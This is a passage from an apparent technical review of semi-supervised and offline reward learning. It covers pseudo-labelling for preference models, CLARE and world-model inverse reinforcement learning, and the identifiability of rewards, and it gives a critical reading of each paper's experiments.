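All four tasks were simulations. A point robot had to get round an obstacle that was 0.2 units high in the labelled setting and 0.5 in the unlabelled one. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, with masses up to 100 times greater in the unlabelled settings. Another version of the arm task showed the target in a camera image and varied its position. Finally, a cheetah-like robot had to jump a wall of 0.2 metres in the labelled setting and 0.5 metres in the unlabelled one. The success rates below cover a range of settings that includes both groups:

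| Task | Labelled settings only | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Arm with varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Wall jump | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In the camera task, S3G succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 69% for the policy from the labelled settings and 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. It also beat regression there.

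Finn and colleagues give two explanations. First, regression fits the reward only on states from the labelled settings, so the network may extrapolate badly to other states. S3G also uses the unlabelled runs to learn the reward, so it can correct such errors in the states the policy reaches. Second, S3G alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, which can give the policy a series of easier goals on the way to the real one.

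The obstacle task supports only the second explanation. The policy trained on the true reward succeeded just 36% of the time, far less often than the policy that never practised with the high obstacle. Even a perfect regression would presumably have done about as badly, so the actual regression's 29% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate it was. S3G learned a reward that was easier to train on, but not necessarily closer to the true one. The wall jump is a better test of the reward because training on the true reward worked best there, but S3G's lead over regression was only six points, averaged over three random seeds.

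### Scoring the frames of an archive

S3G requires an agent to practise in the unlabelled settings. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) instead used a learned reward to score a fixed archive and trained a policy on the result, as ORIL does. In their tasks, the true reward is 1 for each frame in which a robot arm has solved the task and 0 otherwise.

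The label that takes the least effort marks a whole episode as successful. It implies that at least one frame has a reward of 1 but doesn't show which one. Flat labelling gives a 1 to every frame of the episodes labelled successful and a 0 to every unlabelled frame. It therefore mislabels the successes among the unlabelled episodes, whereas ORIL's positive-unlabelled loss allows for them. It also mislabels the early frames of each demonstration, before the arm has achieved anything.

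Time-guided labelling gives the frames of a successful episode a 0 up to some time t₀ and a 1 after it, while unlabelled frames still get a 0. The method is crude because t₀ is the same for all episodes. In these experiments, an episode ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task, or after 400 steps if it never did. If t₀ is 200, a demonstration of 380 steps has 160 frames wrongly labelled 1, followed by 20 correctly labelled 1, and a demonstration of 150 steps has no 1s at all.

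Konyushkova and colleagues therefore refine the labels by cross-fitting, which means that each model labels only data it did not train on:

1. Split the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes at random into halves, A and B.
2. Train one reward model on each half with the time-guided labels.
3. Score the frames in A with the model from B, and the frames in B with the model from A.
4. Use these scores, which lie between 0 and 1, as the new labels. Train two new models on them and return to step 3.

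The models label a frame by its content, not by when it occurs. An image of an unfinished stack may be wrongly labelled 1 in one slow demonstration, but similar images are labelled 0 in many other episodes, so the new label is likely to be lower.

A person can also score every frame of a few demonstrations, though this takes more work. A reward model can then train on these frames alone, or on these frames together with all the unlabelled ones, each marked 0. The 0 is right for most unlabelled frames, because even in a successful episode of 200 steps, only about a tenth of the frames deserve a 1.

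As in ORIL's tests with a simulated arm, there were four tasks with about 8,000 episodes each. Half of the episodes were available for learning the reward, and the number of labelled ones varied by task:

| Task | Marked successful | With scored frames | Scored for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

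The results appear as curves, without exact values. A policy that copied the demonstrations' actions earned between a third and two thirds as much as one trained on the true reward. Flat labels with ORIL's corrections did significantly better than copying. Refined time-guided labels were among the best episode-level methods in every task, and in several cases they came close to the policy trained on the true reward.

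Unlabelled data made a large difference when frames were scored. Models trained on the scored frames alone sometimes failed to beat copying. Adding the unlabelled frames with a score of zero brought the policies close to those trained on the true reward. Scoring eight times as many episodes hardly improved this combined method. The method without unlabelled frames improved a lot but seldom caught up. A model trained only on demonstrations learns little about the rest of the archive, so even rough negative examples help.

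Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that frame scores are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful demonstrations but help when there are only 20 to 50. But to choose t₀ and other settings, they also scored the frames of 59 to 101 episodes from the unlabelled data (last column of the table), more than they scored for training in every task. The method with 16 to 47 scored training episodes therefore required scoring about 95 to 117 episodes in total.

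### Pseudo-labels for preferences

Pseudo-labels are a model's predictions reused as labels for further training. Language-model training also uses them, usually in the form of comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent could learn Atari games and simulated robot movement from people's choices between pairs of short clips, with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. The learned reward model scored the rest, but these unlabelled interactions did not help train it.

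He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, used unlabelled comparisons for this purpose. Each one consists of a prompt and two answers, with no record of which is better. Their method is:

1. Train a preference model on the labelled pairs.
2. Predict the better answer in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs for which the model gives its prediction a probability of at least 0.8, and use the predictions as labels.
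4. Retrain on the labelled pairs and the kept ones, then return to step 2.

A model can learn from its own predictions if it trains only on the confident ones. He and colleagues note that training on all of them would not change the model. Training on the confident ones pushes their probabilities further from one half, and this also shifts the probabilities of similar pairs, including some that were close to one half.

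SSIRL's hat loss works similarly, in effect giving each unlabelled trajectory the label that the current reward already favours. Pseudo-labelling therefore also relies on something like the cluster assumption.

The experiments used about 700,000 comparisons, with most of the labels hidden. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was trained on 43,750 labels, a sixteenth of the total. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers, was 68.8% after training on these labels alone and 84.2% after three rounds of pseudo-labelling. Training on all the labels gave 86.2%, so pseudo-labelling closed almost nine tenths of the gap. For the smaller Gemma 2B, which started with 175,000 labels, pseudo-labelling raised accuracy from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% for training on all the labels.

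### A threshold for single answers

Pairs of answers are less common than single ones. Developers often have large collections of single answers written for ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce examples. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) labels such answers as good or bad by comparing their rewards with a threshold. Its method, SSPO, trains the language model directly, and an answer's reward is the model's average log-probability per token, times a constant.

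To find the threshold δ, SSPO looks at the human-labelled pairs in each training batch. It smooths the rewards of the preferred answers into one curve and those of the rejected answers into another, then chooses the δ that minimises

η · (share of preferred answers below δ) + (1 − η) · (share of rejected answers above δ)

Here η is the assumed share of good answers in the unlabelled collection, so this method needs a class prior too. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.5. In one set of tests, varying it between 0.1 and 0.9 changed the main score by up to 4.4 percentage points. Every unlabelled answer gets a pseudo-label, however close it is to the threshold. To protect against bad labels, training starts with all the weight on the human labels and gradually shifts it to the pseudo-labels.

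The paper also proves that, under demanding conditions, a threshold separating all the preferred answers from all the rejected ones exists with high probability. With 611 pairs, equal spread in the two groups and a 5% chance of failure, the groups' average rewards must be at least nine standard deviations apart. The theorem therefore applies to a model that has already learned to separate the answers very well, and offers little assurance early in training.

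The main experiment used 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unlabelled answers. It measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against reference answers, with a correction for length. Mistral 7B trained with SSPO scored 26.7%, compared with 18.2% for the best baseline in the main comparison. But with the same number of labels, Llama 3 8B trained with SSPO scored 14.8%, about the same as the 14.9% for the self-training method of He and colleagues.

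A test in the appendix shows that most of SSPO's gain with Mistral came from imitating good text, which requires no inference about the reward. Lee and colleagues combined two standard preference methods with plain fine-tuning on the same unlabelled answers, treating all of them as good. These combinations won 26.5% and 25.1% of the time. The second is the fairer comparison because it uses the same loss on labelled pairs as SSPO. That loss alone scored 13.2%, so plain fine-tuning accounts for 11.9 of the 13.5 points that SSPO gained, and sorting the answers into good and bad adds 1.6. With ten times as many labelled pairs, the sorting adds 2.7 points.

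### A separate threshold for each user

People disagree about which answers are good, so the same unlabelled answer may need different labels for different people. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward for each user from a few of that user's comparisons and a shared collection of single, unlabelled answers.

They begin with an ambiguity in rewards that comparisons don't resolve. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to both doesn't change its predictions. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers have rewards of 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are in the right order, but the preferred answer to the second prompt scores far below the rejected answer to the first, so no single threshold can separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

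PerSPL therefore adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a small constant times

((r⁺ + r⁻)/2)²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. This pulls the average of each pair towards zero. Both pairs in the example could then become 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero would work. The penalty is a convention, not evidence about the user. It treats the midpoint of every labelled pair as equally good, even if both answers to one prompt are excellent and both answers to another are useless.

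PerSPL then calibrates the rewards, turning them into probabilities that match how often answers are preferred. For each user, it takes the answers from the labelled comparisons, marks the preferred ones 1 and the rejected ones 0, and fits the best curve that never falls as the reward rises. Suppose six answers have rewards of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with marks of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The answer with reward 0 was preferred and the one with reward 1 was rejected, so the curve can't match both marks and assigns each a probability of 0.5. It assigns 0 to the answers below them and 1 to those above. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, an unlabelled answer with a reward of 2.5 becomes a good example, one with −1.5 becomes a bad example, and one with 0.5 goes unused.

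The reward model then trains on the comparisons and the pseudo-labels together. Before each new round, PerSPL resets the model's trainable weights to random values and replaces all the pseudo-labels.

The experiments used few labels. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers, 19 users supplied 25 comparisons each for the main training. Another 19 supplied 12 each, which PerSPL used only to adapt the trained model to those users. The unlabelled answers came from 3,166 further comparisons. PerSPL predicted 83.0% of held-out choices for the first group and 81.0% for the second, while the best of seven other methods reached 81.3% and 78.4%. PerSPL also had the highest average accuracy on the three other benchmarks, usually by about one percentage point or less.

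These margins don't isolate the effect of the unlabelled answers, because the methods differ in other ways. In a separate test on two of the benchmarks, Xu and colleagues ran PerSPL with and without unlabelled answers. The unlabelled answers added 0.5 to 1.8 points for the users in the main training and 0 to 0.6 points for new users.

### Errors that confirm themselves

The main objection to pseudo-labels is that training a model on its own labels may reinforce its errors. Suppose the good answers in a small labelled set happen to be long. The model may learn to score long answers higher, label the longest unlabelled answers as good, and favour length more strongly after the next round. A confidence threshold won't stop this, because the model's confidence is highest for the pairs that differ most in length. He et al. acknowledge that poor pseudo-labels could spread errors, but expect their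 threshold to limit the damage.

One of the paper's experiments shows how self-training can go wrong. PairRM, a small existing reward model, went through three rounds of self-training without any human labels. Its overall accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, mostly because of a large improvement on safety questions. But on a set of difficult chat questions, where the better answer tends to be the simpler one, its accuracy fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. Llama 3, which kept its human labels in every round, improved on the same questions from 40.8% to 59.2%. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the human labels may not fully explain the different results.

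Cross-fitting deals with errors that come from memorisation. A large network can memorise a wrong label on a frame and then reproduce it as that frame's pseudo-label, but a model that wasn't trained on the frame can't. If both halves of the data lead to the same mistake, such as treating a gripper just above the block as a success, each model repeats that mistake in the pseudo-labels it gives the other.

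The evidence for cross-fitting is encouraging but limited. When Konyushkova and colleagues refined reward models with different training settings, the best policies barely changed from round to round, while the weaker ones caught up. Refinement thus made a poor choice of settings less harmful, and there was no sign of errors building up. But they did not test refinement without the split, so it isn't clear how much of this is due to cross-fitting.

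A confidence threshold is as strict as it looks only if the model is well calibrated. If only 60% of the labels a model assigns with 80% confidence are correct, a threshold of 0.8 lets in many wrong labels. He and colleagues checked Gemma 2B's calibration against the hidden labels. Before self-training, the model was underconfident, so the threshold was stricter than it looked. After three rounds, its probabilities matched the true frequencies more closely. This is good evidence that self-training need not make a model overconfident, at least when it starts with 175,000 human labels.

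PerSPL fits its calibration curves only to human labels, so a wrong pseudo-label can't alter them directly. But the reward model trains on the same few comparisons and probably separates their answers more cleanly than it would separate new ones, so the curves are likely to be too confident. Cross-fitting could also help here by calibrating each model on comparisons it had not trained on, though having only 25 comparisons per user leaves little data to split.

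The clearest test of the objection is to switch off PerSPL's penalty on the pair averages. Adding unlabelled answers then lowered accuracy for the users in the main training by 2.9 to 6.5 points, whereas with the penalty it raised accuracy by the 0.5 to 1.8 points reported above. Both versions used calibration, so calibration alone did not prevent the loss. When there were no pseudo-labels, the penalty made almost no difference to how well the model ranked pairs, so a developer who checked only that would have had no warning.

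Pseudo-labels are also less useful when the unlabelled answers differ from the labelled ones. In a test with simulated users and 20% of the labels flipped, Xu and colleagues found that unlabelled answers added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled answers, but only 0.7 when they came from different ones. A curve fitted to a user's labelled answers can't show whether a given reward means the same thing for answers from another source. Checking this requires human labels for some of the unlabelled data, such as the scores Konyushkova and colleagues gave 59 to 101 validation episodes for each task.

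## Unlabelled data as evidence about the environment

Pseudo-labels are guesses about how unlabelled behaviour should be labelled. A more cautious approach avoids most of this guessing by using the behaviour as evidence about how the environment responds to actions. For example, if a driver brakes hard on wet leaves and the car slides, the recording shows the effect of braking that way, however good or bad the driver was. It is weak evidence about what the expert wants, but the learner can use it to work out what would have happened if the expert had driven differently. Bad drivers may even be more useful for this than good ones, because they do things that the expert avoids.

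A learner that can practise has less need of such recordings, because it can try an action and see the result. As with S3G, practice also corrects a reward that is too high for something the expert never does, a correction that isn't available to a learner with only recorded data. A few expert trajectories constrain the reward in the states the expert visited, but the reward network can take almost any value elsewhere, and a policy that maximises it may favour those other states. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, call this reward extrapolation error. Sun and van der Schaar add that an offline learner can't stray far from its data, so it may struggle to improve on the behaviour it has seen.

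### What the expert's drives leave out

The expert's recordings don't show where other actions would have led, which limits what the learner can infer even in the states that the expert visited. Suppose the expert always brakes before a sharp bend. The natural explanation is that braking has a reward of −1, say, and leaving the road has a reward of −100. This explains the braking only if a car that doesn't brake leaves the road, which the learner can't check from the recordings because the expert always brakes.

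Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved a general version of this in *Offline Inverse RL* and called it a bitter lesson. They consider an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation, and ask which reward functions make this expert optimal whatever the unrecorded parts of the environment are like. If the learner has only the expert's data, every such function gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This is because, as far as the learner knows, braking and not braking might lead to exactly the same place. The two actions would then differ only in their immediate reward, and an expert who disliked braking would have no reason to brake. The learner can therefore be sure only of reward functions that favour whatever the expert did at each step, which is not much better than copying the expert.

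Knowing where just one other action leads changes this. If that action has different consequences from the expert's, some rewards are certain to fit the expert even though they give the other action more immediate reward. A stranger's drive that took the bend too fast can provide this knowledge, even though it isn't an expert demonstration.

### How CLARE uses the two datasets

CLARE, the method of Yue and colleagues, takes one dataset from the expert and one from anybody else. Both record states, actions and next states. It works as follows:

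1. Train several networks on all the recorded transitions, from both datasets, to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Give each recorded state-action pair a weight β, which depends on how uncertain the networks are about it.
3. Improve the policy on short simulated drives in the learned model, using the current reward.
4. Update the reward by reducing the loss below, and return to step 3.

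The loss is

L(r) = Z · avg(r, simulated) − avg(r, expert) − avg(β·r, pooled) + Z · ψ(r)

where each "avg" is an average over the named data, and the pooled data contain the expert's pairs and the unlabelled ones. The last term keeps the rewards small (the experiments use r² for ψ), and Z is 1 plus the average β over the pooled data, which keeps the terms in balance.

Reducing this loss raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the policy does in simulation, as in the maximum-entropy method. The new term raises the reward of recorded pairs with a positive β. For a linear reward without ψ, θ moves in the direction f(E) + f(D) − Z·f(π). Here f(D) is the pooled feature count with each pair weighted by β, and all counts are per-step averages.

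Yue and colleagues prove that, apart from a bonus for randomness, this amounts to looking for a policy whose occupancy measure in the learned model is close to

(ρ(E) + β·ρ(D)) / Z

where ρ(E) and ρ(D) are the shares of the expert's data and of the pooled data that each state-action pair makes up. The target is thus an interpolation between the two. If β is zero everywhere, the policy tries to match the expert alone. If β is 1 everywhere and half of the pooled data come from the expert, the target is three quarters expert behaviour and one quarter unlabelled behaviour. With ten times as much unlabelled data as expert data, the same β makes the target about 45% unlabelled behaviour, so a careless choice of weights could do real harm.

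### The return gap and the weights

To choose β, Yue and colleagues bound how much less reward the learned policy earns than the expert. For true rewards between −1 and 1, and returns measured as a discounted average per step, they prove that

return gap ≤ C · (model error) + 2 · d(policy, expert data) + 2 · d(expert data, expert)

where C = 2γ/(1−γ). The model error is the average error of the learned model's predictions for the pairs that the policy visits in simulation. The distance d between two occupancy measures is half the sum of their absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1.

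Unlabelled data reduce the model error. Under a standard statistical assumption, the error for a given state and action is at most a constant divided by √n, where n is how often the pair occurs in the two datasets together. With four occurrences, the limit is half the constant, and if unlabelled data raise the count to 100, it falls to a tenth. An unlabelled observation of braking lowers this limit as much as one from the expert. Only more expert data can reduce the last term, which is the error from having only a sample of the expert's behaviour.

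The bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. With γ = 0.99, C is 198, and the gap can never exceed 2 when returns lie between −1 and 1. The bound therefore rules out nothing unless the average model error is below about 1%.

The bound is more useful for setting the weights. Moving a share m of the target's visits from pairs the model predicts badly to pairs it predicts well adds 2m to the second term and reduces the first by m times the difference in C · (model error), so the move lowers the bound only if that difference is more than 2. The optimal weights therefore remove the expert's worst-modelled pairs from the target and give their share to the best-modelled pairs in the pooled data.

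In the practical version, the user sets a threshold u on the networks' uncertainty. If 20% of the expert's pairs exceed it, these pairs drop out, and their 20% of the target is split equally among all recorded pairs below the threshold, including unlabelled ones. If no expert pair exceeds the threshold, every β is zero, and unlabelled behaviour affects the reward update only through the learned model.

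A positive β therefore means that the learner can predict what follows an action, whether or not the action was good. A stranger's reckless overtaking can have a positive β if the archive contains enough similar manoeuvres. CLARE can also raise the reward for what strangers did, so it doesn't use their data only to learn about the environment.

### CLARE's results

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots with small datasets. The unlabelled pairs came from either random or medium-quality behaviour. The last column shows what the medium-quality behaviour itself earned:

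| Robot | 5,000 expert pairs | Plus 5,000 random | Plus 5,000 medium | 10,000 expert pairs | Medium behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,858 | 2,974 | 3,613 | 4,991 | 3,496 |
| Hopper | 1,886 | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 | 1,423 |
| Ant | 1,978 | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 | 3,969 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,714 | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 | 4,668 |

Random data made no clear difference on three robots and lowered the score on Half-Cheetah by about a third. The standard deviations with random data ran from 156 to 281, so the small changes could be noise. (Another table in the paper gives 2,874 instead of 2,974 for Walker.) Medium data helped on all four robots, and on two of them it was almost as good as doubling the expert data.

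This doesn't show that the gain came from better knowledge of the environment. On every robot except Hopper, the score with medium data is within 5% of what the medium behaviour earned by itself, as one would expect if the policy had partly copied that behaviour. CLARE can copy behaviour through the positive weights and through an extra term in the policy update that favours the actions in a subset of the data. Yue and colleagues list both good actions in the medium data and better coverage as reasons for the gain. The failure of the random data is also inconclusive, because a robot that moves at random may never reach the states where knowledge of the environment would help.

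Adding medium data had little effect on the scores. In a separate test with 5,000 expert pairs, using 50,000 medium pairs instead of 5,000 changed the scores by between −0.3% and +6.5%. With the medium data fixed at 50,000 pairs, raising the number of expert pairs from 2,000 to 100,000 increased the Half-Cheetah score from 4,754 to 11,122. These results fit the bound, in which unlabelled data can't reduce the error in the sample of expert behaviour.

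CLARE scored higher than five other offline methods in 11 of 12 combinations of robot and data. Its lead was largest with random data, where CLARE scored 2,874 on Walker and the next best method scored 257. But for each combination, the experimenters tried three values of u and chose the one with the highest final score, and computing that score requires the true reward. On Half-Cheetah with random data, the score ranged from 453 to 1,119 depending on u.

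Yue and colleagues also used the learned reward to train a policy in the real simulator. They report that the reward was highly instructive and that training was even more stable than with the true reward, but the only result they give is a curve. This is some evidence that the reward works outside the learned model. They attribute the stability to the reward's built-in penalty on risky behaviour. Such a reward is convenient for training, but it mixes what the expert dislikes with what the learner was unsure about.

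### Using strangers only for the world model

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) first train a world model, a set of networks that predict the next state, on the recorded transitions. They then define a penalty U(s, a) that is large where the networks are uncertain. Finally, they look for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable, assuming that the expert plans in the world model to maximise the reward minus the penalty, plus a bonus for randomness.

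The reward update is the same as in the maximum-entropy method. For a linear reward it is f(E) − f(π), where f(π) now comes from trajectories simulated in the world model. The learner never tries to match strangers' behaviour, which affects the reward only by changing the learner's predictions. Because U is separate from the reward, a user who later obtains a better model can drop the penalty and keep the reward.

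The experiments used 5,000 expert demonstrations and several sets of transitions for the world model:

| Robot and transitions | Zeng and colleagues | CLARE | Copying the expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 3,015 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 7,641 | 841 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Walker, medium | 3,989 | 237 | 2,329 | 5,384 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 3,347 | 3,350 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
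| Half-Cheetah, medium and expert | 11,231 | 623 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 4,201 | 960 | 2,329 | 5,384 |

For a given robot, every row used the same demonstrations. Half-Cheetah's score rose from 7,641 to 11,231 when the other transitions covered the expert's part of the environment better. This is the best evidence in either paper that knowledge of the environment helps, since the method can't simply copy the additional behaviour through its reward.

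Zeng and colleagues argue that CLARE scores poorly because, when expert data are scarce and the archive is large, it learns to match the behaviour in the pooled data as a whole instead of the expert's. With the practical weights, this can happen if the threshold removes most of the expert's pairs. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that matched the medium behaviour on Half-Cheetah would score around 4,700 by Yue and colleagues' figures, far more than CLARE's 841. In Yue and colleagues' own test with 50,000 medium pairs, CLARE scored 4,978.

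Yue and colleagues built a baseline close to Zeng and colleagues' method, combining maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a cautious planner in a learned model. It scored −0.2 on Half-Cheetah with 5,000 expert and 5,000 medium pairs. Each group got poor results from something like the other's approach, so tuning probably explains part of the difference. It is still reasonable to worry that poor data can pull a policy away from the expert. CLARE's loss on Half-Cheetah with random data is cleaner evidence for this because CLARE's own inventors ran the test.

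Zeng and colleagues also learned a reward from one set of transitions, used it to score a different, unlabelled set, and trained a new policy on the scored set. They report that this performed about as well as learning directly from each set. *TROFI* (2025) scores its archive in the same way, using a reward learned from ranked trajectories.

### How much the recordings must cover

A world model for driving will never be accurate everywhere, but Zeng and colleagues prove that it only needs to be accurate on the state-action pairs that the expert visits. Their algorithm maximises an approximation to the probability of the expert's actions, and the approximation's error is at most a constant times the model's average error on those pairs. The number of transitions needed to keep the error below ε grows with the number of such pairs and with 1/ε². For a linear reward, they also prove that the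 algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

This is compatible with the bitter lesson, which concerns the actions that the expert didn't take. The theorem compares all rewards by how well they predict the expert when planning takes place in the learned model, and that model may be wrong about the other actions. In the example of the bend, a learner that has never seen a car fail to brake is uncertain about the result, so the penalty U already discourages failing to brake. The method can then predict that the expert brakes without learning that the expert minds leaving the road. That may be enough to imitate the expert on the same road, but it is a poor basis for reusing the reward elsewhere.

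Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, deal with the unknown actions explicitly. They start with a candidate reward r and ask how far from optimal the expert would be if r were the true reward:

gap(r) = J*(r) − J(E, r)

Here J*(r) is the most that any policy can earn under r, and J(E, r) is what the expert earns. A gap of zero means that r fits the expert perfectly, and a small gap means that it nearly does. (The rewards with no gap make up the feasible reward set.)

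Estimating J(E, r) and J*(r) requires different data. The expert's trajectories show how often the expert visits each state and action, which determines J(E, r). For a linear reward, J(E, r) is θ·f(E). J*(r) depends on what all the other policies could achieve, so the learner needs information about the environment, which a second dataset, collected by anyone, provides. The expert's own data can serve as the second dataset, but it contains nothing about the actions the expert avoids.

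Even unlimited data may not determine the gap. Suppose a driver at a junction always goes straight on, and nobody in either dataset ever turns. The candidate reward is 1 for being at the junction, 1 for being in a village and 0 for being on the road ahead. If the turning leads to the village, the driver has missed a reward of 1 and the gap is 1. If the turning leads back to the same road, the gap is 0. Each dataset would be the same in both cases.

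The algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, therefore computes a lower and an upper limit:

1. Add up the candidate reward along each expert trajectory and average the totals.
2. In the second dataset, count how often each state-action pair leads to each next state. Keep a list of the pairs that never occur.
3. Work backwards from the last time step to find the best possible total, assuming that every pair on the list leads to the worst next state.
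4. Repeat the calculation, assuming that every such pair leads to the best next state.
5. Subtract the expert's average from both totals.

If the expert's average is 70 and the two calculations give 72 and 100, the gap is between 2 and 30. Recordings of the missing actions would narrow this range, even if the drivers who took those actions had poor judgement.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both limits are within ε of their values with unlimited data from the same sources. For a single candidate reward and trajectories of H steps, this requires on the order of H²/ε² expert trajectories and H⁵/(ε²·d_min) trajectories in the second dataset, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the second dataset's policy visits any state-action pair at a given time step. A further term ensures that each pair with nonzero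 probability appears at least once.

The coverage condition is unusual because it requires only that the second dataset contain enough examples of whatever its drivers do. The dataset doesn't have to cover the whole environment, or even the expert's part of it, and the formula doesn't include the drivers' skill. Rare events require much more data. If these drivers skid on a certain bend in one drive out of 10,000, it takes about 30,000 drives to have a 95% chance of recording a single skid, and many more to estimate what happens next. A dataset with more varied driving can therefore need to be larger to meet the guarantee, but it also leads to a narrower range.

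To simplify the analysis in their 2024 paper, Lazzati and colleagues assumed that the second policy sometimes takes the expert's action wherever the expert goes. The 2025 guarantee doesn't need this stricter coverage assumption. The earlier paper adds a check that also allows for errors in the estimated dynamics. Its algorithm, PIRLO, sorts candidate rewards into those that almost certainly fit the expert, those that almost certainly don't, and those for which the data are inconclusive. In its bounds, the number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on the required accuracy, because an expert who always acts the same way in a given situation only needs to be observed there once. Greater accuracy requires a larger second dataset.

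Both papers' offline guarantees require small, finite sets of states and actions, so they don't apply to camera images or the simulated robots. Lazzati and colleagues point out that their definition of coverage itself prevents the 2025 algorithm from scaling to large environments.

Earlier results on transferring a reward to an environment with different dynamics also assume coverage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids these assumptions and lets the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates. In driving, the learner might ask the instructor to demonstrate on ice, which it can't do if it has only a fixed archive.

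### Recordings without actions

SSIRL and MESSI can use recordings that contain only states, but the methods in this section can't do so directly, because they all learn from a state, an action and the next state.

Without the actions, the same observations can support opposite conclusions about the reward. Suppose a roadside camera shows that 30% of cars slide at a bend, but not which drivers brake. Perhaps every car has a 30% chance of sliding, whatever the driver does, in which case an expert who brakes must have a reason other than preventing a slide. Or perhaps the 30% who don't brake always slide and the others never do, in which case braking suggests that the expert wants to avoid sliding.

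Recordings without the pedals still contain some information about the environment. They show that a car can slide at this bend, and that cars which slide end up in the ditch rather than across the river. If other recordings include the pedals, the learner could also train a model to guess the missing actions from how the car's state changes. This should work well on a dry road, where braking visibly slows the car. It would work badly on ice, where a car that brakes and slides may look just like one that never braked.

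The archive must also come from the same environment as the expert's drives, even when it includes actions. Recordings of lorries, for example, give the wrong braking distance for a car. If the learner pools them with the expert's drives, the lower count-based error in CLARE's bound is misleading, because more lorry recordings only make the estimate more precise around the wrong distance.

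## Does unlabelled data narrow down which reward is right?

Suppose the learner has worked out from an archive of strangers' drives exactly how every action affects the car, and has watched the expert long enough to know the expert's policy exactly. No estimation error remains, but many rewards still fit the expert's policy. Whether the strangers' drives can rule any of them out is a question about identifiability, and answering it requires a precise description of the feasible reward set.

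### A formula for the feasible reward set

Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the expert expects to earn from state s onwards. A driver who takes action a in state s, and then drives like the expert, expects r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)], where E averages over the possible next states s′. If a is the expert's own action, this total equals V(s). Otherwise it can't exceed V(s), because the expert is optimal, so it falls short by some amount ζ(s, a) ≥ 0. (This penalty is unrelated to the trajectory ζ.) Rearranging gives

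r(s, a) = V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

with ζ(s, a) = 0 for every action the expert takes. Metelli and others proved in 2021 that the converse also holds. Any values for V and any non-negative penalties give a reward for which the expert is optimal.

The two terms that contain V form a shaping reward with potential Φ = −V. If V is the same everywhere and all the penalties are zero, the reward is constant. If V is 1/(1−γ) everywhere and every action the expert avoids has a penalty of 1, the formula gives 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for all others, which merely restates the expert's behaviour.

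With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 500 numbers. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, V accounts for 100 of them and the penalties for 400. Even if we know the expert's policy perfectly, we therefore learn only that the 400 penalties are non-negative, which doesn't fix any of the 500 numbers.

### What each kind of data fixes

Suppose somebody scores the expert's action in every state. The penalties on these actions are zero, so the scores satisfy

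r_E = (I − γP)V

where r_E lists the scores, I is the identity matrix and P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. Each row of P adds up to 1 and γ is below 1, so I − γP has an inverse, and V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r_E. In other words, a learner who knows what the expert earns at each step can add up the expert's future earnings.

For an action the expert avoids, the scores give only an upper limit on the reward, r(s, a) ≤ V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)], so the size of any penalty remains unknown. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that braking at a bend earns 0.5 and keeps the car on the road, and that a car in the ditch stays there and earns nothing. Then V is 5 on the road and 0 in the ditch. If a car that doesn't brake also stays on the road, not braking earns at most 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. If it ends up in the ditch, the limit is 5. When no reward can exceed 1, a limit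 of 5 rules nothing out, and not braking could earn the full 1.

Scoring only the states the expert visits would determine V in those states, since the expert never leaves them. Determining a penalty as well requires scoring the action the expert avoids.

The maximum-entropy model treats the penalties differently. It assumes that the expert acts somewhat at random and takes worse actions less often, so the formula becomes

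r(s, a) = V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)] + log π(a|s)

if reward is measured on the model's own scale. An action that the expert takes 1% of the time has a penalty of about 4.6, because log 0.01 is −4.6. The learner can read every penalty off the expert's policy, and only V is unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that knowing V then identifies the whole reward. The penalties come from the assumption about randomness, however, and an expert who is careless in some other way would make them wrong.

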